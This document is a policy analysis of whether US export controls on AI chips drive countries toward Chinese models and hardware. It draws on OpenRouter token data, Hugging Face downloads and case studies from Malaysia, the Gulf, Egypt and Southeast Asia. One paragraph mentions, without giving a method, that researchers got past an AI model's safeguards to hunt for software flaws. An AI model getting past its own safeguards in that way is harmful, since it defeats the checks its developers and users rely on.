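OpenRouter gives developers a single connection to hundreds of models from different companies and publishes how many tokens each model processes. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), its study with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, covered about 100 trillion tokens. It found that Chinese open-weight models' share of all tokens rose from as little as 1.2% in late 2024 to a peak of nearly 30% in some weeks, and averaged 13% over the year to November 2025. The study also reports that usage had settled at "roughly 30%", but that figure covers open models from every country.

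Analysts who leave out closed models get a much higher Chinese share. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) looked only at the most used open models on OpenRouter and found that Chinese ones had 72.7% of tokens in January 2026. Most OpenRouter tokens still went to closed models in late 2025, so this figure describes a minority of the traffic.

Chinese models became the largest group on OpenRouter as a whole in 2026. *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques*, an analysis by the French business site JDN, found that the platform's traffic grew from about 21 trillion tokens in September 2025 to more than 380 trillion in August 2026. American models led until early 2026, but from about 19 March Chinese models were ahead almost every day, and in July they had nearly two thirds of the total.

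The weekly rankings that Chinese media report overstate Chinese models' lead on OpenRouter. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) gives 111 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 19 trillion for American ones in the week to 22 November, but those totals cover only the nine most used models, six of them Chinese. OpenRouter processed 210 trillion tokens that week, so about 80 trillion went to models outside the top nine.

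The table shows how much the reported totals leave out. All figures are in trillions of tokens. The September figures come from Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), and the October figures come from *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* in Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper.

| Week in 2026 | All models | Chinese total as reported | American total as reported | Not assigned to either |
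|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7–13 September | 127 | 61 (48%) | 22 (17%) | 44 (35%) |
| 5–11 October | 172 | 87 (50%) | 19 (11%) | 66 (39%) |
| 16–22 November | 210 | 111 (53%) | 19 (9%) | 80 (38%) |

In the November week, Chinese models had at least 53% of tokens and American models between 9% and 47%, depending on where the unassigned tokens went. For the October week, Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026) reports shares of developers' requests by company, without the top-nine limit. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had 40.3%, and Chinese companies 48%. The Chinese lead was much larger in the token totals for the same week, at more than four to one.

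### Who uses OpenRouter

OpenRouter's customers are unusual because they are often developers comparing models and prices, while a company that wants only OpenAI's models can buy access from OpenAI. JDN found that OpenAI never led OpenRouter's monthly ranking in the year it studied, probably because OpenAI's customers mostly buy from it directly. Yicai Global notes that OpenRouter's data exclude AI companies' own sales, cloud platforms, consumer apps and models that companies run themselves. OpenRouter is also small. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* estimates its annualised revenue at $140 million in July 2026.

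Most of this use probably takes place outside China. Aubakirova and colleagues found that English accounted for 83% of tokens and simplified Chinese for about 5%, though programmers in China also send a lot of English and code. In 2025, about a third of the tokens that Chinese open models processed went to role-playing games and fictional characters, and 39% to programming and technology, so the ranking is weak evidence of what a hospital or ministry would choose.

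Free offers can also lift a model for a while. xAI led the ranking from September to November 2025, when it gave some of its models away, and then dropped out of the top five. A free Nvidia model reached the top ten in late November 2026, according to *Yapay zekâ pazarında Çin rüzgarı sürüyor*, an article on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber. But free offers don't explain the Chinese lead. JDN calculates that free Chinese models account for only about 10% of OpenRouter's traffic.

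Chinese models don't necessarily run on Chinese companies' machines. DonanımHaber reports that more than 40 providers offer DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash on OpenRouter. OpenRouter's token ranking therefore measures the spread of Chinese models, not of Chinese cloud services or chips.

### Price as a reason to choose a Chinese model

Developers pay for each token, so they see price differences that most chatbot users don't. In mid-2025, DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens for R1, and OpenAI charged $2 for GPT-4.1. By October 2026, according to Dong-A Ilbo, DeepSeek's cheapest rate was $0.15, while OpenAI charged $2 for GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic charged $4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Developers using V4.1 Flash through OpenRouter paid an average of about one cent per million input tokens, because hosts compete and charge little for text that the model has recently processed.

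DeepSeek's continued lead after a price rise is weak evidence that developers would stay if Chinese models cost as much as American ones. Global Times reports that DeepSeek raised prices considerably for its latest flagship models in mid-August 2026 and still led the October ranking. Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, took the ranking as an endorsement of Chinese models' abilities and reliability as well as their cost. But the top model was the cheap V4.1 Flash, and DeepSeek doesn't set the prices that other hosts charge.

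Chinese developers' large share of tokens also brings in much less money because their prices are low. Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) estimates that premium companies charge 10 to 30 times as much per token as others. If that holds for the three American models in November's top nine, they took 63% to 84% of developers' spending on those nine models, with only 15% of the tokens. Tunguz (2025), an American investor, argues that closed models don't need to compete on price because they have won the paying customers.

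Tunguz also reports that most models on OpenRouter lose 60% to 70% of their users within a month. That makes it easy for a good new model, Chinese or American, to gain users. For models, at least, this weakens the critics' warning that customers who choose Chinese technology will be hard to win back.

Chinese models have attractions besides price. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* describes Western users who know that DeepSeek avoids questions about Taiwan or Tiananmen but don't mind, because they want help with code or customer service. Open weights also let companies use the models without sending data to China. Price probably matters most in choosing among models that are good enough for the job, and there are now many of those.

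### Downloads and adapted models

Lambert and Brand also counted downloads of about 1,500 language models from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. By March 2026, people and programs had downloaded Chinese models 1.15 billion times, American ones 723 million times and European ones 163 million times. Chinese models took the lead in late July 2025. Among new models that other people made by training an existing model further, the share based on Chinese models rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026.

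Download counts don't measure how many people use a model. Lambert and Brand count every request for a model's files, so a program that fetches the same model each time it runs a test may add thousands of downloads without anyone reading an answer, while a company that downloads a model once and serves a million customers from its own servers adds only one. Small models dominate the totals because they are cheap to run and convenient for testing. By 23 May 2026, Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny model from Alibaba, had 108 million downloads, more than four times as many as DeepSeek's R1.

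China's lead in downloads comes mostly from Alibaba, whose Qwen models account for 942 million of the 1.15 billion Chinese downloads. All other Chinese developers together have about 208 million, less than half of the 476 million for Meta's Llama models. Lambert and Brand also list the most downloaded models in seven size classes, and an American model leads in four of them. Among models with 100 to 250 billion parameters, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 38 million downloads, six times as many as the next most downloaded.

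The download figures sort models by their developer's country, not the downloader's, so they can't separate downloads in China from those abroad. They do leave out ModelScope, a similar Chinese site that some Chinese developers use. Better figures on where people run open models are scarce. Wang and Siler-Evans cite data from Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, in which Chinese and American models are about level. However, they date the source to May 2024, eight months before the release of R1, one of the models it supposedly covers.

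Some Chinese models also reach users under American names. *Chinese AI Models Surpass US Peers by Global Usage* (Lv, 2026) reports that the American coding company Cursor admitted building its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 after users noticed in March 2026. A count of visits to Chinese websites would miss the programmers who used Composer 2. Jin and colleagues found that scientists often mention Qwen and DeepSeek in their papers, which also suggests that Chinese models are more common in technical work than in everyday chat.

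### How the United States can have 93% of visits and China most of the tokens

| Measure | Date | Chinese share | American share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to chatbot websites | August 2025 | about 6% | about 93% |
| Tokens on OpenRouter | August 2025 | about 16% | not given |
| Tokens on OpenRouter | 16–22 November 2026 | at least 53% | 9% to 47% |
| Downloads from Hugging Face, in total | to March 2026 | 56% | 36% |
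| New adapted models on Hugging Face | February 2026 | 70% | not given |

Chinese services' 6% share of visits and Chinese models' 53% share of OpenRouter tokens were measured fifteen months apart. In August 2025, when American services had 93% of visits, Chinese models had only about 16% of OpenRouter's tokens, according to Wang and Siler-Evans. They say this roughly matches the 6% share of visits, which is generous, but the gap was much smaller than the one between 6% and 53%. The 2025 data don't show whether Chinese services have since gained visits too.

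The measures also cover very different groups. Aubakirova and Midha (2025), in a post introducing their study, put OpenRouter's users at more than 5 million developers, while chatbot sites receive billions of visits a month. But a developer's programs can process far more text than a person does by chatting. If a typical chatbot visit takes 3,000 tokens, the 8.2 billion visits of August 2025 would come to about 25 trillion tokens, while OpenRouter processed more than 380 trillion in August 2026. If Chinese models had two thirds of OpenRouter's tokens, they would process more than 60% of the combined total, even with American services receiving 93% of the chatbot visits.

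That calculation leaves out the access that American companies sell directly to developers. Wang and Siler-Evans estimate that such sales brought in about 28% of OpenAI's revenue in 2024 and about 85% of Anthropic's. Including the tokens from those sales would raise the American share, perhaps enough to reverse the result. So neither the 93% figure nor the 53% figure is a share of world AI use.

The difference between the measures matters more to the backfire argument than their average. Chinese companies kept only part of the surge in visits, which they must serve with their own compute, but did well with models that other people can run. A chip shortage would produce this pattern, as in the invented example of a country that loses a quarter of its compute. The same pattern would also result from American chatbots being better known and, for most people, also free.

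### Releases, chip rules and what would tell them apart

The sharpest changes in these series follow new models. Traffic to Chinese AI websites jumped after R1, which came out seven weeks after the December 2024 limit on high-bandwidth memory and one week after the AI Diffusion Rule. Neither rule can explain the jump. DeepSeek had designed and trained V3, the basis of R1, before the memory limit, and people don't need to buy chips to visit a website. A new rule would also have affected all Chinese developers, but the surge came almost entirely from DeepSeek, while other Chinese services kept growing steadily.

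France's Mistral was the first to lead downloads on Hugging Face, followed by Meta with Llama 3, and then by Chinese developers after DeepSeek's V3 and R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3. Each country or region had more than half of downloads while it led. France and the United States took the lead without facing chip controls, so a popular open model can take the lead quickly wherever it comes from.

Chinese models took their lasting lead on OpenRouter about two months after Washington loosened its policy on chip sales to China in January 2026. JDN attributes the lead partly to a wave of low-priced Chinese releases. DeepSeek had slipped to seventh place in March, then released V4 in late April and was first by June. The Chinese share of website visits was falling in the months after the April 2025 licence requirement for the H20. The series therefore don't show use of Chinese AI rising after each tightening.

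In the week of 16–22 November 2026, when the remote access rule took effect, the top Chinese models processed 6.7% fewer tokens and the top American models almost 30% more. By about the end of the month, one DeepSeek model was processing 100 trillion tokens a week, up from 65 trillion. Weekly figures swing this much even when the rules don't change, and data centres that already rented to Chinese customers have until February 2027 to get a licence.

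This evidence doesn't rule out that the controls helped China spread its AI. Any effect of the 2022 and 2023 rules on developers would reach users a year or more later, when a model came out. Good timing data can show that users respond to new models, but not why those models were cheap and open.

Comparing similar models from countries with and without controls would help more. Lambert and Brand compare a model's downloads with those of the tenth most downloaded model of its size at the same age. After 180 days, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had about 20 times as many downloads as that model, while DeepSeek's V3.2 had fewer than its equivalent throughout the period they tracked. Users evidently adopt American open models when good ones exist. China's advantage seems to come from publishing good open models more often, so the controls matter only if they explain why Chinese companies publish so many.

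If chip scarcity drives openness, the Chinese developers with the fewest chips should publish the most and gain the most users. Alibaba, one of China's largest cloud companies, probably has far more chips than the start-ups, yet its models have by far the most downloads. That counts against scarcity as the main cause, although Alibaba is also short of chips and has its cloud business to promote. A proper test would need each company's chip supply by year, which Chinese companies rarely disclose.

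Testing the claim that countries refused American chips turn to China requires comparing countries. The AI Diffusion Rule would have capped chip exports to Portugal but not Spain, so a researcher could check whether Chinese models gained more in Portugal after January 2025. The RAND results offer only a hint, which is that Chinese services gained little in South Asia even though India also faced a cap. Because the rule never took effect and chatbot traffic doesn't measure chip purchases, the best evidence would be what each country's data centres bought and which models they ran.

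## How individual governments have chosen between American and Chinese AI

Governments rarely publish what their data centres contain, so most evidence about their choices comes from announcements, contracts and officials' statements when a deal causes trouble. This evidence mainly tests the claim that countries buy Chinese chips when the United States restricts their access to American ones. A purchase of Chinese chips supports that claim only if it came after the American restriction and the buyer would otherwise have bought American chips.

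### Malaysia's Huawei project

On 19 May 2025 Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, launched a national AI system that would run a DeepSeek model on Huawei chips. According to her prepared remarks, quoted in a Bloomberg story carried by the Taipei Times (2025), Malaysia would be the first country to use Huawei's Ascend servers "at national scale" and would install 3,000 units by 2026. The system she launched was much smaller. According to Developing Telecoms' *Malaysia ministry backtracks on use of Huawei GPUs in sovereign AI stack*, Teo said a Malaysian company, Skyvast Cloud, was running it on eight Ascend chips, which would fit in one server. CRN Asia's *Skyvast's US$160 million AI infrastructure project draws govt clarification* names Huawei and Leadyo, a Chinese company that tests chips, as Skyvast's partners.

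Teo's office withdrew her remarks about Huawei the next day and gave no reason. Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia and that the government had bought none. On 21 May the trade ministry said the government had not developed, endorsed or coordinated the project, according to The Star's *Malaysian govt not involved in Skyvast-Huawei AI initiatives, Miti clarifies* (2025). Teo and Huawei could both have been right if the eight chips reached Skyvast through a partner, but that is a guess.

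The week before the launch, BIS had warned that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" could break its rules, then removed those words during a dispute with Beijing. The day after Teo's speech, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote on X that "the full Chinese stack is here". A day later, China's commerce ministry threatened legal consequences for anyone who helped carry out the American measures, as Lim reported in *The U.S. is targeting Huawei's AI chips* (2025). A Malaysian company therefore risked trouble with Washington if it used the chips, and with Beijing if it refused them to comply with the American measures.

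In *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026), Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, attributes the retraction to American pressure, probably rightly. In its statement of 21 May, the trade ministry said that such a project would have to pass legal, operational and reputational checks, and promised that Malaysia would comply fully with export control laws and new guidance from global regulators. Malaysia had a lot to lose. It has attracted nearly US$100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. That is about 600 times the value of the Skyvast project, and much of the investment depends on American chips.

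Sacks used the episode to argue that the administration was repealing the AI Diffusion Rule "just in time". The timing supports him, because Skyvast and Huawei must have planned the project while the caps were still due to take effect. But the caps would have done little to keep American chips out of the project. Three thousand of Huawei's 910Cs have about as much processing power as 2,270 H100s, and under the rule a Malaysian customer could have bought about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. If the units were the weaker 910Bs, American chips of equal power would have fitted within one year's allowance.

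Teo also justified the project by saying that the data would stay on servers in Malaysia and that Malaysians would manage it, according to w.media's *Malaysia caught in crosshairs of US*. Servers with Nvidia chips could have met that aim too, so this reason better explains why Malaysia wanted its own system than why it wanted Huawei's.

### Lobbying against the AI Diffusion Rule

Other governments facing caps between January and May 2025 mostly asked Washington for better terms. The caps would have covered 17 of the 27 members of the European Union. On the day BIS released the rule, European commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič expressed concern and argued that selling chips to Europe was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Poland, which Washington had left out of the top tier, also protested.

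India also faced a cap on American AI chips. On 30 January 2025 its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced suppliers for about 18,700 AI chips, more than three quarters of them H100s and H200s from the American company Nvidia. He also said that India would host models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on Indian servers to keep users' data in the country. DeepSeek's release of R1 ten days earlier explains the choice of model better than any chip rule does.

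Malaysia's project was the closest thing to a change of supplier in those four months, and Malaysia disowned it. This is only weak evidence against the critics, because governments that disliked the rule had little reason or opportunity to switch. The caps never took effect, so buyers could keep ordering American chips, and Huawei had almost no AI hardware in its data centres abroad. The repeal also rewarded those who had complained to Washington.

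Microsoft warned about a loss of confidence, which may take more than four months to show. Sharma thinks developing countries now have reason to doubt both suppliers, since Washington announced limits on these countries' computing power in January and dropped them by May. A government that went through this might buy American chips today and still want a second supplier for its next data centre.

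### American chips on conditions in the Gulf

American chip controls pushed G42, the leading AI company in Abu Dhabi, away from Chinese hardware, roughly the opposite of the effect critics predict. An October 2023 rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips to the United Arab Emirates. That December, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company would phase out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 the following April, in a deal that the American and Emirati governments supported.

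In November 2025 the US Commerce Department gave G42 a larger reward, authorising it to buy chips with the computing power of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. It gave the same allowance to Humain, a Saudi state-backed company. Both had to meet security and reporting conditions. Earlier that year the Emirates had promised to finance American data centres at least as large as the ones it was building at home.

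The licence requirement worked as a bargaining tool because Washington was willing to grant licences and Nvidia had better chips to sell than Huawei, which was offering the region a few thousand older Ascends at most. The Emirates could also afford the terms, which meant paying for data centres in the United States as well as their own. Few governments can do that, so a poorer country under the same requirement might get no such deal.

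American conditions on hardware also did not keep Chinese models out of the United Arab Emirates. In September 2025, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi and G42 released K2 Think, an open reasoning model. Its developers built it from a version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and ran it on chips from Cerebras, an American company.

### A Huawei cloud in Egypt and mixed models in Southeast Asia

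Huawei opened a cloud region (a group of data centres serving one area) in Egypt in 2024. Sharma reports that the company launched an Arabic language model with it. An American cap could not have caused this, because the AI Diffusion Rule was still months away. Egypt needed licences for advanced American chips under the 2023 rule, but the default was to approve them.

The Egyptian case is weak evidence about Huawei's AI hardware. Rhodium Group found in early 2025 that none of Huawei's data centres abroad could run AI, so the Arabic model may have run on machines elsewhere, or Rhodium may have missed some equipment. Most cloud customers want storage, databases and ordinary computing, which Huawei can supply without its Ascend AI chips. A customer that keeps its records on Huawei's cloud may later find it convenient to rent AI there too, once Huawei has AI chips to install.

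Sharma also finds that the developers of Southeast Asia's flagship models use both American and Chinese base models to avoid depending on either country. AI Singapore, a government-funded programme, built earlier versions of its SEA-LION models on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, and in November 2025 it released one built on Alibaba's Qwen. Such developers take an existing model and train it further on text in Indonesian, Thai and other regional languages. If they switch base models, they have to repeat that training, but they can keep their text and computers. Switching between Chinese and American models is therefore much cheaper than switching between Chinese and American chips.

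### The five countries under licence since November 2026

Singapore and Malaysia responded to the 16 November rule by offering to cooperate. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the next day that his government could help American officials check companies there, though Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls. He noted that most advanced chips recorded as sold to Singapore never enter the country. According to Head Topics, Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue in 2025 but used only 1% of the chips. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, then agreed with Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, to work out how legitimate users could keep their access.

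Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data-centre operators on 18 November to comply with the BIS rule on remote access to US AI chips. Shortly before the rule appeared, he had said that operators would have to disclose how many AI chips they imported and how much power they used, according to The Vanguard's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

Neither government threatened to buy from China. Washington had given them reasons not to, since the Commerce Department said it might impose import restrictions or new licence rules on countries that tolerate evasion, as Stan reported in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026). Huawei also still had many Chinese customers waiting.

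Investors expected the rule to hurt business. IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation* reports that on 17 November shares in MN Holdings and Critical Holdings, two Malaysian companies exposed to data-centre building, each fell nearly 20%, while YTL Power, which works with Nvidia, lost almost 10%. Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies in Singapore, expects new projects to be delayed by months. In CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*, he says that lenders hold back when they can't find out when the chips will arrive, and that some Malaysian deals had stalled even before the rule.

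Nvidia had lobbied against the rule, arguing that limits on remote access would backfire on the United States, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). But Hendrichs expects operators with Chinese tenants to suffer most, and these operators are unlikely to replace Nvidia's chips with Huawei's, because a Chinese company would gain little by shipping scarce Ascends to Malaysia and renting them back when it could install them at home.

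Local customers have an easier alternative in American clouds, because BIS exempts companies with headquarters in the United States. Amazon, Google and Microsoft can keep bringing chips into all five countries as long as they report them. Hendrichs expects firms that rent from American clouds to notice less change than those that want their own chips, such as telecoms companies, research institutes and national AI projects. The rule therefore gives most users a reason to move to an American cloud. It gives a reason to consider Huawei mainly to buyers who want to control their own hardware, as in Malaysia's 2025 project.

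### Why the telecoms precedent only partly fits

People who fear that China will win AI customers abroad often compare AI with mobile networks. In 2006 ZTE, a Chinese state-controlled manufacturer, offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion of Chinese state credit to build a national network. Sharma writes that no Western lender would match the offer, and that the credit did not require Ethiopia to open up its economy. The government kept control of its telecoms, and mobile subscriptions rose more than tenfold in five years.

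The terms were less generous in other ways. Ethiopia awarded very large contracts without competitive bidding and owed repayments for more than a decade. It lost so much bargaining power that it split the next contract between two Chinese companies, ZTE and Huawei, so it could play them against each other.

Rich countries have also found it expensive to remove Chinese equipment. The US Congress first set aside $1.9 billion to take it out of rural American networks. Approved costs grew to $4.98 billion, Congress added $3 billion, and six years later the work is still unfinished. Sharma notes that there is no publicly confirmed case of a state using a Huawei back door for spying. In her view, China gained its power by being hard to replace, as any supplier of essential equipment can.

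Ethiopia's telecoms network shows how hard it could be for a country to change chip or cloud suppliers later. But China could finance that network because ZTE could build as much equipment as its customers ordered. Loans alone will not let Huawei make Ascend chips it lacks the memory for. The case also does not support the idea that American controls cause Chinese exports, since ZTE won the Ethiopian contract sixteen years before the first AI chip rule. It won with cheap loans and few conditions, which Chinese companies could offer again even if Washington lifted every control.

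The comparison is weakest for downloadable weights. A government that has copied a model's files can keep them, run them on any suitable machine and replace them with another country's model without changing any cables. Sharma accepts this and calls the present dependence shallow, because a ministry that can retrain an American model next quarter is still free to switch. She worries about what Chinese companies supply alongside the models. Huawei has promised to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa and 300,000 in Pakistan, and the skills they learn will be easiest to use with Huawei's products. Moonshot's licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with it.

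Sharma also expects the models to help sell Chinese chips. In August 2025 DeepSeek released a model that used a number format designed for the next generation of Chinese chips. When its next major model appeared in spring 2026, chips from eight Chinese companies could run it on the day of its release. But for now, engineers can adapt a Chinese model to American chips within days, and Sharma acknowledges that no model has become a standard that forces users to choose particular hardware. Foreign users will be locked in, as she fears, only if that changes or if they come to rely on engineers and software tools tied to Chinese models.

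### An American control on models, not chips

A brief US restriction in June 2026 tested how foreigners react to losing an American model. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards that let them hunt for security flaws in software. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Two weeks later the Commerce Department let trusted American organisations use Mythos again. It withdrew the whole restriction on 30 June, after Anthropic promised to report malicious use and work with the government on future releases.

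A control on models works much faster than one on chips, because customers can lose access overnight to a model that runs on its developer's machines, while chips they already own keep running. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, writes that export law deals with transfers of goods, software and technical information across borders, and fits badly when the model stays in the United States and foreigners use it over the internet.

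Rivals had alternatives to offer during the ban. The Chinese companies 360 and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) and Japan's Sakana AI all released systems that reportedly matched Mythos on some tests. NDTV's *Did The US Get Insecure About the AI Arms Race* quotes Sagar Vishnoi, co-founder of Future Shift Labs, who doubted that the systems were equal to Mythos because 360 had reported its own scores and Sakana's product passed questions on to other companies' models. He still thought they could soon have filled the gap.

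None of this shows governments switching to Chinese AI. *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026) gives examples of companies using Chinese models, namely the American start-up Lindy, the American cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and the Canadian company Shopify. All three did so to save money. An eighteen-day ban would have given a ministry little time to consider a new supplier. The ban may still influence later government contracts, because an official choosing between a closed American model and a downloadable Chinese one can now point to a time when the American one stopped working.

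### Beijing's possible limits on weights

That advantage depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish their best models, which Beijing may not allow. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, July 2026) reported that Chinese authorities had discussed export limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence.

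The licence requirement for large models would cover weights, source code and training methods. It would apply to any model that crosses at least one of three thresholds, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

| Threshold in the draft | Chinese models that had crossed it by October 2026 |
|---|---|
| 10²⁶ calculations used in training | None; the largest used about 2 × 10²⁵ |
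| 2 trillion parameters | Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Qwen 3.8 |
| World top ten in performance, usage, safety or another measure | Depends on which ranking officials use |

Bloomberg's report in The Straits Times, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), describes narrower limits, which apply to models that companies trained on "important data", a Chinese legal category for information that could harm national security or the economy if it leaked. If that condition applies to every model, the draft might cover very few. Otherwise, the size threshold alone will soon cover many, since Alibaba plans models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

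The draft also has large exceptions. It would not cover technology that is already public, and open-source exports could get licences automatically. Foreigners could still use restricted models through Chinese apps and websites. Exporters have had to register covered transfers since 16 October, but Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) says it is still unsettled which activities they must register. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the licence rules as a proposal.

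If Beijing grants licences freely, foreign users may notice little. If it refuses them, both countries' controls would hinder Chinese AI companies. Beijing would push the companies away from publishing weights, which takes almost no computing power, and toward serving foreigners from Chinese-run machines, which takes the chips that Washington denies them. Chinese models would probably spread more slowly abroad, and governments that chose them to keep control of their data would lose the most. Those governments could keep using the versions they already had, but would have to trust a Chinese service with their data to use newer ones.

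Companies may already be adjusting to the draft rules. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba launched its latest flagship Qwen without the weights. This is weak evidence that the draft influenced Alibaba, because the company had also kept an earlier flagship, Qwen2.5-Max, closed. ChinaTalk points to an incentive for companies to publish very large models before the rules become final, because they would then not need a licence for them.

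### How far the cases can be generalised

Officials' statements are good evidence of what they wanted. Teo and Vaishnaw talked about keeping data at home, Ethiopia wanted credit without economic conditions, and G42 wanted the best chips enough to give up Chinese hardware. The cases also suggest that a limit on third countries might drive a buyer to China when the buyer wants its own machines, cannot meet or afford American terms, and has a Chinese supplier ready to deliver. None of the AI cases clearly combined all three. Malaysia came nearest, but it could have bought most or all of the same computing power from Nvidia, and Huawei said it had not sold the chips.

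These cases can't show how often governments behave in each of these ways. Reporters wrote about Malaysia because a minister contradicted herself while the White House was watching. A ministry that quietly orders Nvidia servers rarely makes the news, and one that downloads Qwen signs no contract for a journalist to find. Governments that buy Huawei's chips now have a reason to keep quiet, because they saw what happened to Teo. Press reports could therefore miss Chinese sales as well as exaggerate the few that become public.

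## What happened when the rules were tightened, loosened and tightened again

Washington has changed its export rules several times since April 2025, so the same companies can be compared before and after each change. If the backfire argument is right, tightening should push Chinese companies toward Chinese chips and open-weight models, and loosening should win back some customers for Nvidia and slow Huawei down. Opponents of the argument expect tightening to slow Chinese developers and loosening to speed them up, and they think Beijing will favour Chinese chips in either case.

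### The H20 between April and October 2025

The ban on the H20 lasted about three months. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence to export the chip to China, and in mid-July it said it would allow sales again. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended that April, so it lost a large business as well as the stock it wrote off.

During the ban, Chinese developers had trouble serving the users they already had, as the opponents had predicted. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* describes slowdowns, usage limits and dropped connections. Moonshot admitted on X that its new K2 model was very slow, and DeepSeek reportedly postponed a model to avoid the same problem. Tencent said in 2025 that it was keeping scarce AI chips for itself instead of renting them to cloud customers, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent says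 new US chip curbs won’t hurt cloud revenue*.

Mint's account also supports the critics on one point, since hosting companies with better access to Nvidia chips could serve users that Moonshot and DeepSeek could not. But DeepSeek published V3 and R1 before the H20 ban began, so the ban can't explain why it published them.

Most Chinese buyers did not go back to Nvidia after Washington relented in July, although the backfire argument implied that they would. On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, which Nvidia denied, and officials reportedly urged companies to avoid the chip. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that November that H20 sales were about $50 million in the latest quarter, roughly 1% of the figure before the ban. She said large orders had never materialised because of geopolitics and growing competition in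 China.

Chinese companies also kept working on replacements. Silicon UK's *Chinese Companies Showcase AI Advancements* reports that at the end of July, two weeks after the reversal, Chinese model developers and chipmakers including Huawei announced two alliances to make their products work together. They probably planned the alliances while the ban was in force, so the announcements are better evidence of what the ban encouraged than of how companies reacted to its end.

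Critics went further, concluding from the episode that the restrictions weren't working. In August 2025, Hindustan Times' *China’s Z.ai and America’s Self-Defeating AI Strategy* cited Z.ai's new open-weight model, GLM-4.5, as proof. Its main evidence was that the model ran on only eight H20s, but these are American chips, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. The essay also claimed that China was shipping chips abroad several years ahead of schedule, although the foreign sales that reporters documented in 2025 were small. It cited a forecast by the research firm Bernstein that Nvidia's global market share would drop 12% that year, but it appears to have confused the global market with the Chinese one, where Bernstein expected Nvidia's share to fall from 66% to 54%.

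### H200s that Washington approved and Beijing kept out

The H200 was a better test because it is much stronger than the H20, and Chinese companies wanted it badly. President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell it to approved Chinese customers, and BIS set the terms in January. Besides the volume cap and the laboratory tests, the US government would collect 25% of the chips' value. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that it collected this share through a tariff charged when the chips entered the United States on their way to China. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said the sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem".

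Few of the chips arrived, so they did not have either of the expected effects on any scale. Critics of the controls had hoped that Chinese developers would return to American hardware, while defenders had feared that the chips would strengthen Chinese AI.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licensing figures on 19 November 2026. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* reports that the Commerce Department approved 879,000 of the 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips that companies asked to ship to China between December 2025 and May 2026. According to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD got all the chips they requested, while Alibaba got 75,000 of roughly 950,000.

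| Stage | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Companies asked to ship, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million |
| Washington approved | 879,000 |
| H200s waiting in Hong Kong, November 2026 | about 600,000 |
| Licensed sales to China that Nvidia recorded from August to October 2026 | $2.4 billion, or 80,000 to 96,000 H200s at an assumed $25,000 to $30,000 each |

Together, the chips that companies sought had more computing power than the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimated China had in total that April. Applicants who expect rationing may ask for more than they need, but demand was clearly large.

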